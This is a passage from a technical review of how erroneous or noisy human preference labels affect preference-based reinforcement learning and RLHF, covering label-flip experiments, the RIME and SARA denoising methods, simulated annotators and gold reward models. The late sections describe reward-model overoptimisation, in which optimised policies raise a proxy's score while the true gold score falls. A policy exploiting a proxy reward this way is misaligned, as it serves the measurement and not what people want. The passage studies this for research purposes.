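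What the figures do rule out is a labeller who mostly follows the true reward and makes occasional mistakes. The answers had either no visible relation to the reward or a slightly negative one. This makes the performance of agents trained on them surprising:

| Training signal | Method | Score, pen-human | Score, pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | CQL | 44 | 42 |
| True reward | IQL | 54 | 51 |
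| Human labels | DPPO | 76 | 75 |
| Human labels | Method of Yang and colleagues | 70 | 89 |

Agents trained on labels that usually contradicted the true reward scored higher on that reward than agents trained on it directly. Yang and colleagues concluded that poor labels were the main limit on their method's performance in these tasks. To support this, they added random errors to oracle labels for a four-legged robot, and every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%. But it is hard to see how the pen labels could have produced the scores in the table if they were equally uninformative.

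One explanation is that the labels reflected a sensible standard that the reward measures badly over short clips. For example, a person might prefer a clip in which the hand moves the pen steadily into position, while another clip has a higher reward because the pen started closer to its target.

Another explanation is that the labels hardly mattered. The recordings include skilled human demonstrations, and a method that stays close to them can do well regardless of the labels. Yang and colleagues avoided the D4RL benchmark, which includes the pen tasks, in their main experiments because offline algorithms can perform well there even with wrong rewards. The pen scores are also unstable. When Rajaram and colleagues repeated these tasks, DPPO did worse than the other methods on pen-human, and scores on single test episodes ranged from below zero to 179. Training the same methods on coin-flip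 labels would show how much of the performance came from the recordings.

Rajaram and colleagues view labels from the same collection very differently. They use the correlation between learned and true rewards to measure how well a method has captured people's preferences, arguing that the labellers' instructions closely match the coded rewards. Their example is Hopper, where both the instructions and the reward favour speed and stability.

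This is broadly plausible for Hopper, but the instructions and the reward combine these goals differently. Kim and colleagues told labellers to rank a Hopper clip lower if the robot landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further. The coded reward adds up forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort, so enough extra speed can outweigh an unsteady landing. The instructions for the two-legged walker also told labellers to mark down slipping or walking on one leg, and the reward has no term for either.

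Elsewhere in their paper, Rajaram and colleagues note that human labels and true rewards often fail to align. In one Hopper dataset, they found that people had preferred some clips with low true reward. Their argument is also of little help with the pen tasks, because the instructions that Kim and colleagues published cover the mazes, Hopper, the walker and the robot arm, but not the pen. Without the pen instructions, it is impossible to tell whether the labellers did what they were asked to do.

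### When a contradiction is an error

A labeller who prefers a steady Hopper to a faster but unsteady one has followed the instructions, but the label still counts as wrong if the steady clip has the lower return under the true reward. "Label error" can therefore mean either a slip, such as a wrong key press, that the labeller would take back on reflection, or a disagreement, where the labeller would defend the answer even though the true reward favours the other clip.

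The share of labels that contradict the reward mixes the two. Let s be the probability of a slip, and d the share of pairs on which the labeller's considered judgement goes against the reward. If slips are equally likely on all pairs, the contradiction rate is

c = s(1 − d) + d(1 − s)

because a label contradicts the reward when there is either a slip or a disagreement, but not both. A slip on a pair where the labeller disagrees with the reward produces a label that happens to match it.

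For the drone annotator, c was 0.393. The table shows how different slip rates could produce this figure, and what would happen if the annotator labelled the same pairs again. If slips are independent, the two answers match when the annotator slips both times or neither time, with probability (1 − s)² + s².

| Slip rate | Disagreement with the reward | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
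| 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 5% | 38% | 91% |
| 10% | 37% | 82% |
| 20% | 32% | 68% |
| 39% | 0% | 52% |

Every row fits the published agreement of 60.7% equally well but predicts a very different result for a repeat test. Repeating even 100 pairs would distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, and would take less than half an hour at the annotator's pace. Metcalf and colleagues couldn't run this check on their much larger dataset because their platform didn't allow anyone to judge the same pair twice.

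In a repeat test, people may remember their earlier answer, so the second showing should come after a delay and with the clips in swapped positions. Slips are more likely on close pairs, so the repeated pairs should include both easy and hard ones. A labeller can also make the same mistake twice. For example, if the camera hides a drone's sideways drift, the labeller will miss it both times. Showing the pair again from another angle could reveal such a mistake.

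Asking several people about each pair can show whether their departures from the true reward are independent or shared. If each labeller followed the true reward but had an independent 39% chance of error on each pair, two labellers would agree on only 52% of pairs. Much higher agreement would mean that they share a standard, or a misperception, that the reward doesn't capture. Okabe and colleagues applied this reasoning to the scientists who compared crystals.

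Low agreement between people is harder to interpret, because they may be careless or may want different things. Having several people label the same pairs twice can separate these cases. If each person gives the same answers both times but different people prefer different clips, their preferences differ, and a majority vote would discard some of those preferences instead of correcting mistakes.

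People can also judge the finished agents. For their maze tasks, Kim and colleagues again served as the evaluators, comparing pairs of agents without knowing which method had trained each one. Over 40 trials per comparison, they preferred the agents trained with the Preference Transformer. The same test could help explain the late gap in the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, who scored their agents only on the coded reward. If new evaluators preferred the standing agent trained on human labels, its lower return (0.61 against 0.96) would reflect a difference between what people wanted and what the coded reward measured. If they preferred the agent trained by the oracle, the human labels had not captured what people wanted.

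## What wrong labels do to the learned policy

When a person's labels contradict the true reward, it is hard to tell how many of the contradictions are slips. Researchers therefore often study the effect of slips by adding errors themselves. They reverse a chosen share of the labels at random, train an agent on the result and measure its true return. They repeat this with different shares to plot return against error rate.

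### The flip experiment and its 50% limit

A wrong label affects the policy through the learned reward, and the resulting error can grow. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the agent's estimates of its future reward can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 100δ.

In a simple version of the experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped simulated labels for four Quadruped tasks, with 2,000 comparisons per task. With no labels flipped, their method's return averaged 847 across the tasks, compared with 631 for the best rival. Their method's return fell gradually as they flipped more labels, but it was still higher than every rival's with 20% flipped.

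At 50%, randomly flipped labels are no better than coin tosses, so no method can learn anything from them. Most of the information is gone well before that:

| Flip rate | Right labels minus wrong ones, per 100 | Most information per label, in bits | Clean labels worth 1,000 of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 80 | 0.53 | 640 |
| 20% | 60 | 0.28 | 360 |
| 30% | 40 | 0.12 | 160 |
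| 40% | 20 | 0.03 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the (1 − 2ε)² rule from Chowdhury and colleagues, which is only a rough guide for reward networks.

Some researchers flip human labels instead of oracle labels, which adds noise to labels that are already noisy. Suppose 25% of a person's labels contradict the true reward. Flipping 20% of all the labels at random raises that share to 35%, because some flips correct wrong labels, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. A curve that runs from 0 to 40% added flips would then cover only error rates from 25% to 45%, and it may look flat because the labels were poor from the start.

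### Mistakes in the Atari labels

Ibarz and colleagues found mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels. To test the effect of such mistakes, they added them to oracle labels at several rates, using the full schedule of 6,800 labels and the same set-up as the human runs. Rates of 5% to 10% had only a minor effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human labels did clearly worse than oracle labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, but the team singles out only Montezuma's Revenge as sensitive to mistakes at the observed rates. Random mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in Breakout and Pong, where the labellers had favoured hitting the ball over scoring points.

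Montezuma's Revenge may be so sensitive to wrong labels because its rewards are sparse. Suppose 95 of every 100 pairs contain no points and should be ties, and a labeller gets 10% of all pairs wrong. If a mistake on a tie produces a preference, the labels will include nine or ten false preferences from the ties and only four or five correct ones from the other pairs.

### Wrong labels and ties in B-Pref

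Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO (an updated version of the 2017 method), with their six simulated labellers. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, which never prefer the worse clip. They often did badly with Mistake, which flips 10% of labels, and Stoc, which errs mainly on close pairs. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks.

On Quadruped, the agents did better with Equal and Skip than with Oracle. Lee and colleagues show these results only in charts, but Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of labeller and published the numbers, averaged over five runs:

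| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped, return | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press, success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Hammer, success | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

Flipping one label in ten more than halved the return on Quadruped but reduced it by only 15% on Walker. The advantage of Equal and Skip over Oracle is less certain, because the standard deviations were 66 to 194 points on Quadruped and 34 to 45 percentage points on Hammer. Still, two teams found this advantage on Quadruped.

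An agent can learn more from a tie than from a correct choice when two clips are almost equally good. If two clips of a stumbling robot have true returns of 20.0 and 20.1, the oracle prefers the second, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the gap between their learned returns widens, however small the true difference is. To widen the gap, the network has to reward some detail that differs between the clips, such as the angle of one leg. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two learned returns are equal, so a tie trains the network to treat such details as unimportant.

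Ties also carry information about the size of the difference between two returns, which an oracle's choices don't. Equal would label a pair with returns of 20.0 and 20.1 a tie but choose a winner between 20 and 40, so the network can learn which differences are large. The Quadruped results suggest that ties can be useful, although *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* excludes them from its experiments on the grounds that they don't help distinguish between clips.

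### How RIME sorts the labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts from the observation that neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. If a label still has a large loss after some training, it is therefore more likely to be wrong. RIME repeats the following steps whenever it updates the reward network:

1. It calculates how far each recorded label is from the network's prediction, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the labeller chose one clip, this is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded answer.
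2. It keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses labels whose divergence is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. This means that the network gave the recorded answer a probability below 0.1%.
4. It leaves out the labels in between.
5. It trains the network on the kept and reversed labels together.

The lower threshold changes during training:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + β(t) × s

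Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update. The first two terms come from a lower bound on the loss of a wrong label. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the network gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small.

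The last term is the standard deviation s of the divergences times a weight β(t), which falls from 3 to 1 and is unrelated to the rationality constant. The term allows for the unfamiliar clips that the agent keeps producing, on which even correct labels can have a large loss.

For example, if ρ is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 2.85 early in training and 1.85 later. A label to which the network assigns a probability of 10% has a divergence of 2.30, so RIME keeps it at first but leaves it out later. RIME leaves out a label with a probability of 1% at both stages and reverses one with a probability of 0.05%.

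In the team's tests, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. At those thresholds, RIME keeps a choice only if the network gives it a probability of at least 38% on Walker or 49% on Button Press. On Button Press, it therefore trains almost entirely on labels that match the network's own predictions. This works if the network is mostly right, but if it starts out wrong, the filter removes the labels that could correct it.

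RIME therefore gives the reward network a warm start by training it during exploration, before any labels arrive, to predict the agent's reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This also makes the switch to learning from preferences less abrupt. PEBBLE discards its value estimates at the switch and relearns them from a reward network trained on few, noisy labels, which can undo what the agent gained from exploring.

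### RIME from 10% flips upward

With the number of labels held constant, the results over five runs were as follows. The figures are returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the other two tasks:

| Task and labels | RIME, 10% | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
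| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 47% | 41% | 2% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

RIME's advantage is clearest when 20% of the labels are flipped. At 30%, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. The paper's main learning curves look better because the label budget rises with the flip rate. The budget doubles at 20% on every task and doubles again at 30% on Hammer. These curves show how well RIME can perform with enough labels, but they understate the damage from the flips.

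Extra labels helped RIME more than PEBBLE. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the label budget raised RIME's success on Button Press from 39% to 80%, but PEBBLE's only from 18% to 22%. RIME's warm start and filter each helped little alone. On Walker with the doubled budget, RIME scored 741 with both, 483 with only the warm start and 457 with only the filter, compared with 431 for PEBBLE.

The team also tried simpler remedies with 30% of labels flipped. Label smoothing left PEBBLE almost unchanged, with a return of 425 on Walker and 28% success on Button Press. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that smoothing hardly weakens a wrong label on a lopsided pair. Adaptive denoising training (ADT), which leaves out the labels with the largest losses, reached 572 on Walker and 74% on Button Press. ADT could leave out at most 30% of labels, which matched the true flip rate, a number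 a real project wouldn't know.

At still higher flip rates, extra labels helped less. On Walker at 40% flips, RIME scored 498 with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. At 45%, it scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. With 10,000 random labels it scored 217, which is roughly the score to expect from a method that learns nothing from its labeller.

A lack of information doesn't fully explain this failure. By the rough rule above, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, and 1,000 labels with 30% flipped carry only about as much as 160. Yet RIME scored 555 with the 10,000 labels and 741 with the 1,000. The filter may be part of the problem, since it can't separate right labels from wrong ones until the network's predictions are fairly good.

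### How SARA avoids fitting pairs

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, doesn't predict who wins each comparison. It uses the labels only to divide the clips into two groups:

1. All preferred clips go into one set and all rejected clips into another. Clips from a tied pair go into both.
2. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers. A second network combines many clips into a single list that represents the whole group.
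3. At each round of training, SARA splits each set randomly in half. It trains the networks to give similar lists to the two preferred halves, similar lists to the two rejected halves, and different lists to preferred and rejected halves.
4. After training, the complete preferred set produces one fixed list of numbers.
5. The reward at each step is the similarity between this list and the list for the agent's behaviour so far.

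A flipped label puts a bad clip among the preferred ones and a good clip among the rejected ones. In a Bradley-Terry model, that label directly pushes the bad clip's return above the good one's. SARA's loss has no term that does this, and the bad clip is only one of many in its set. The network can lower its loss by learning what most of the preferred clips have in common.

The drawback is that SARA ignores which clips were compared with each other. Suppose a labeller compares clips with returns of 1 and 2, and clips with returns of 8 and 9. Even with perfect labels, the preferred set contains 2 and 9 and the rejected set contains 1 and 8, so the rejected 8 is far better than the preferred 2. The method needs pairs varied enough for good clips to win more often than bad ones.

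Rajaram and colleagues flipped human labels for six sets of recorded behaviour, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs, and ran every setting eight times. Their rivals were the Preference Transformer, the same method with ADT added, and DPPO, which trains the policy without a reward network. The average scores over the six datasets were:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
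| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer with ADT | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76, so SARA had no measurable loss with up to 20% added label flips. One variant kept the contrastive training but compared individual clips instead of groups, then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward. On one Hopper dataset with 20% flips, this variant scored 64, while SARA scored 83. This supports the idea that SARA's robustness to wrong labels comes from grouping the clips.

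The individual curves are much less regular than the averages. On the same Hopper dataset, the Preference Transformer scored 74, 86, 50 and 59 as the flip rate rose. On another dataset, DPPO's score fell from 108 without flips to 29 at 20% and then rose to 55 at 40%. More flips are unlikely to have helped, so chance must account for part of these changes. With so few labels, the score can depend heavily on which ones the program happens to flip.

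Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each rival is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate as independent even though they come from only six datasets.

Wrong labels can also damage the learned reward much more than the agent's score. On recordings of a two-legged walker that include expert behaviour, the correlation between the Preference Transformer's reward and the true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11 when 20% of labels were flipped, and to −0.14 at 40%. The agent's score fell only from 110 to 109 and then to 94. The results of a flip test on good recordings may therefore depend more on the recordings than on the method's resistance to errors.

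### Errors that depend on the clips

Random flips affect easy and hard pairs equally often. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, tests errors that depend on what the clips contain. It defines several kinds of noise and uses N(A, B) for the probability that the labeller reverses the correct answer.

**Similarity noise** makes mistakes more likely when the clips are alike:

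N(A, B) = min(1, 1 / ‖A − B‖²)

Here ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the clips, each treated as one long list of numbers. A second version compresses the clips with a neural network (an encoder) before measuring the distance.

**Feature-magnitude noise** depends on quantities such as joint torques, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and confuse the viewer:

N(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(1 + |Δ|) × sign(Δ)))

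Δ is the average size of the torques in clip A minus the average size in clip B. The printed formula can't be the whole procedure, because with the clips in random order its average flip rate is always 50%, whereas the experiments used rates of 10% to 40%. For example, if Δ is 3, the formula gives an 80% chance of a flip, but swapping the clips changes this to 20%.

**Margin noise** depends on the learner's own reward network:

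N(A, B) = 1 if |R(A) − R(B)| < t, and 0 otherwise

R is the learned return, and the threshold t is set so that the desired share of pairs falls below it. The pairs with wrong labels change as the network changes.

**Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by a weighted sum:

score = α × feature score + (1 − α) × uncertainty score

The feature score comes from similarity or magnitude, and the uncertainty score is high when the learned returns are close. The weight α was 0.5 for the similarity hybrids. For the magnitude hybrid, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and was selected separately for each task and flip rate. If the selection favoured the most damaging value, the magnitude hybrid had an advantage in the comparison.

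Mistakes on similar clips are hard to detect because they don't produce unusual losses. If the learned reward gap between two clips is 5, a correct label has a loss of 0.007 and a wrong one 5.007, so the wrong label stands out. If the gap is 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. Both are below 0.97, where RIME's threshold settled on Walker, so RIME would keep the label whether it was correct or wrong. RIME can find wrong labels on pairs where one clip is clearly better. Such mistakes are common with random flips but rare with similarity noise.

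A mistake that is hard to detect isn't necessarily harmful. If two clips really are almost equally good, preferring the wrong one teaches the network little that is false. The results reflect both effects. The table gives returns for RIME and PEBBLE, averaged over Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with RIME first in each cell:

| Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 692 / 589 | 505 / 441 | 383 / 377 | 177 / 153 |
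| Similarity, direct distance | 602 / 535 | 501 / 431 | 371 / 299 | 240 / 146 |
| Similarity, encoded distance | 629 / 522 | 554 / 443 | 420 / 290 | 146 / 174 |
| Magnitude | 705 / 541 | 579 / 472 | 427 / 214 | 164 / 100 |
| Margin | 642 / 588 | 490 / 440 | 292 / 249 | 79 / 167 |
| Direct distance and margin | 550 / 598 | 466 / 442 | 273 / 353 | 87 / 173 |
| Encoded distance and margin | 640 / 539 | 473 / 488 | 283 / 323 | 152 / 185 |
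| Magnitude and margin | 576 / 514 | 456 / 403 | 290 / 241 | 76 / 76 |

At every noise rate, RIME did worse on average with margin noise or any of the three hybrids than with random flips. Similarity noise alone was often no worse than random flips, and magnitude noise was easier to handle at rates up to 30%, perhaps because large torques give the mistakes a recognisable pattern. The most extreme case was Cheetah at 40% noise, where RIME scored 309 with random flips but only 2 with margin noise and 0.04 with the hybrid of direct distance and margin. PEBBLE scored 188 with margin noise and 280 with the same hybrid.

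On the three walking and running tasks, at least one of three methods without explicit denoising (PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF) scored higher than RIME in 45 of the 84 combinations of task, flip rate and clip-dependent noise. The abstract states that such methods can beat RIME in the majority of settings, which is true only if RIME is compared with the best of the three in each setting. RIME came first in 46% of the combinations, whereas four equally good methods would each come first in about a quarter. It beat PEBBLE in 54 of the 84.

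Many of RIME's losses to PEBBLE were on Cheetah, where it lost in 18 of 28 combinations, compared with 4 of 28 on Quadruped. Each setting had five runs, and standard deviations were often above 100, so many of these comparisons could have had the opposite result.

The random-flip results also differ from those Cheng and colleagues reported. On Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% flips, they measured 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. With the same budget and flip rate, RIME scored 363 and PEBBLE 535 in the 2026 experiments. Both teams found RIME well ahead on Quadruped. Some of RIME's advantage on Walker may therefore depend on chance or implementation details.

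A filter can do better if it is designed for the kind of mistake the labeller makes. In a test on Walker with similarity noise, a version of RIME that left out the most similar pairs, in a share equal to the known flip rate, consistently beat ordinary RIME. Training on only the least similar half of the pairs also helped at 30% and 40% flips. In practice, someone would first have to find out that the labeller's mistakes follow this pattern.

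### Whether the flips resemble human error

Flip rates of 10% to 40% cover most of the disagreement rates that studies have measured between people and a coded reward. Rajaram and colleagues justify their choice of flip rates with published error rates of 5% to 38% and a 25% rate of disagreement among labellers. But 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of only about 15% if two labellers err independently on two-way choices.

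Two sets of labels with the same error rate can also contain different kinds of errors. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics taught the Hopper robot to do backflips. They knew only the goal, and each gave 100 labels per algorithm without knowing which algorithm had produced a pair. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

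If those contradictions had been random flips, 100 labels would have been about as useful as four clean ones. That is hardly enough to teach a backflip, especially since RIME had trouble at 40% random flips even with thousands of labels. The students probably contradicted the reward mostly on close pairs, or preferred a somewhat different backflip. Simulating their labels with random flips at the measured rate would have greatly overstated the harm.

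At low error rates, experiments that flip labels at random can understate how much human labeling errors harm the learned policy, because random mistakes partly cancel out, unlike a consistent bias such as the preference for hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout.

Margin noise doesn't resemble human error very closely either. A person who can't see a difference will guess right about half the time, but margin noise reverses every label below its threshold. People also can't see the learner's predictions, so they can't concentrate their mistakes where the network is least certain. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* leaves for future user studies the question of how often people make the kinds of mistake it simulates.

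A more realistic test would start by having people label some pairs twice, so that researchers could fit the error rate to the visible difference between the clips. The rate should approach 50% when the clips look the same and fall to a small constant when one is obviously better. Lee and colleagues' program can produce this pattern with a finite β and an ε above zero, and it can add ties and skipped pairs. Researchers would have to extend it to model mistakes about details that people can't see, such as torques, because a labeller who misses them makes the same mistake every time.

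Differences in goals need a separate test. Researchers could give the simulated labeller a slightly different reward from the one used for scoring, then score the agent on both. If the agent does well on the labeller's reward and badly on the other, it has learned the labeller's goal, and filtering out wrong labels should not be expected to change that result.

The comparison between noise types would be fairest if every setting had the same number of labels and the same overall error rate. Each setting also needs several independent draws of the label errors, since one unlucky draw can distort a small dataset.

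## AI models as labellers and as the reference reward

No formula measures how good a summary or a chatbot's answer is, so researchers who work with text have no coded reward to hide from the learner. They still want the instant labels an oracle provides, and a final score that shows whether the training worked. Two kinds of AI model can stand in for the coded reward. A gold reward model is a large network, already trained on human comparisons, whose scores researchers treat as the truth. A simulated annotator is a language model that reads two answers and picks one, as a person would.

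### Gold reward models

The gold-model design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the policy, writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers and labels the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs.
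3. A smaller reward model, called the proxy, learns from these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the proxy's score. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

As the policy was optimised harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is called overoptimisation, and the Atari agents trained on frozen rewards had failed in a similar way. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

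KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, it falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

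More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many labels raised it substantially.

All these labels were free of errors, like an oracle's. The team had also tried sampling labels according to the gold scores, but the results were noisier.

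### Simulated annotators with added noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted simulated labels that would lead researchers to the same conclusions as human labels. They built 13 annotators from three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003) with varied prompts, two of which asked the model to prefer long or short answers. They also reversed 25% of the training labels at random by replacing half of all training labels with coin tosses, which halved the cost of labelling.

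Without the reversals, the annotators matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of comparisons. A fourth person matched it on 66%. Some single GPT-4 prompts did slightly better, at up to 68%, but their answers were too consistent. When Dubois and colleagues measured how often one answer departed from the majority of three others from the same source, they got these rates:

| Source of labels | Departures from the majority |
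|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| 13 annotators | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| 13 annotators with 25% reversals | 43% |

This variability changed the results of training. With human labels, and with the 13 annotators plus reversals, stronger optimisation improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the answers did not get worse. A researcher using only that prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but PPO did better with human labels.

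The noisy simulation ranked methods in almost the same order as people did. The rank correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.98 across eleven systems, and 0.94 among the systems that the team had trained itself. The second comparison is fairer, because for the other systems only the evaluation was simulated.

People's departure rate is about halfway between the rates with and without reversals, so a flip rate below 25% would probably have matched people better.

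### Where the 25% flip rate comes from

Five months after *AlpacaFarm*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added the same flip rate to the gold-model design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They justified it by saying that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, citing *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In that work, pairs of labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons between two summaries, as did pairs of researchers, while labellers and researchers agreed with each other on 77%.

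As in the repeat tests described earlier, though, two sets of answers differ more often than either one is wrong. If the labellers err independently, 73% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%. The usual setting of 25%, which is based on that agreement figure, is considerably noisier and would produce agreement of only 62.5%. By the rough (1 − 2ε)² rule used earlier, 46,000 labels are worth about 21,000 clean ones at a 16% flip rate but only 11,500 at 25%.

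Coste and colleagues put typical human agreement at 60% to 75%. The lower figure appears to come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose the best of four texts. Random answers would match 25% of the time in that task and 50% of the time with two texts, so 60% agreement is much further above chance with four texts than with two.

Uniform label flips also don't account for some pairs being harder to judge than others. Agreement between the researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights, but people can also adopt a colleague's taste, so the rise doesn't prove that most disagreements were mistakes.

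### What noisy gold labels change

Coste and colleagues tested whether several proxies are safer than one. They trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For example, if the proxies score one answer at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer at 2.5, the first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, because one proxy rates it far too highly. The second answer ranks higher under the lowest score, and also under the average with a large enough penalty.

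With error-free labels, none of the three combinations overoptimised under best-of-n sampling, and they improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. The plain average now overoptimised, which a test using only error-free labels would have missed, while the two cautious combinations still did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious combinations reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. A single proxy trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final score.

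Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory predicts that the gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K))

where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. If K is much larger than ln M, the extra optimisation has no reliable information to work with. If it is smaller, some of the information in the labels goes unused. On this curve, doubling the labels from 150,000 to 300,000 brings about three quarters of the gain from doubling 600 to 1,200.

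For the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. That is more than Coste and colleagues flipped, but these errors mostly affect pairs of answers with similar gold scores. The predicted curve still fitted well. With best-of-n sampling and the smallest proxy, it explained 95% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 99% for clean labels. Aouad and colleagues suspect that, when labels are noisy, the scores follow the curve closely only with more labels.

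A good fit shows that the curve keeps its shape despite the noise, but not how much the noise lowers the gold score. They left a test with human preferences to future work.

### Simulated and human rankings in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of simulated annotators against the people they imitate. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One version was the original model. Two had been trained on human preferences, one with the preferences pooled and the other with an adjustment for each user. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

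GPT-4o then role-played as each participant, using that person's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one condition it ranked the four versions after reading the participant's actual conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own.

Over all the trials, the simulated and human results were almost identical. Kirk and colleagues fitted a strength to each chatbot from each set of rankings, and the strengths correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. Predicting a particular person's ranking worked much less well:

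| Source of the prediction | Correct favourite | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

The last row measures self-consistency. Participants also rated each chatbot from 0 to 100, and in 68.8% of trials their highest-rated chatbot was the one they had ranked first. They gave both answers in the same sitting, so a repeat test weeks later might give a lower figure. The right-hand column converts the published rank correlations (Kendall's τ), assuming no ties.

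Aggregate agreement can be nearly perfect while individual predictions are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The published odds ratios imply that people ranked the four chatbots first in roughly 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of trials. Imagine a simulator that takes everyone's real rankings and hands them out to the wrong people at random. Its totals would be exactly right, but it would name a given person's favourite only

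0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16² ≈ 27%

of the time. A rule that always named the most popular chatbot would be right about 33% of the time, so GPT-4o did no better than this rule when it held its own conversations. Reading the participant's conversations did add some information about the individual.

A correlation over four chatbots can also easily be close to 1 when some are clearly better than others. In the condition with the 0.99 correlation, GPT-4o ranked the top two in the wrong order. Anyone relying on its ranking to decide whether adjusting the chatbot to each user was worthwhile would have reached the wrong conclusion, although humans also saw little difference between the two.

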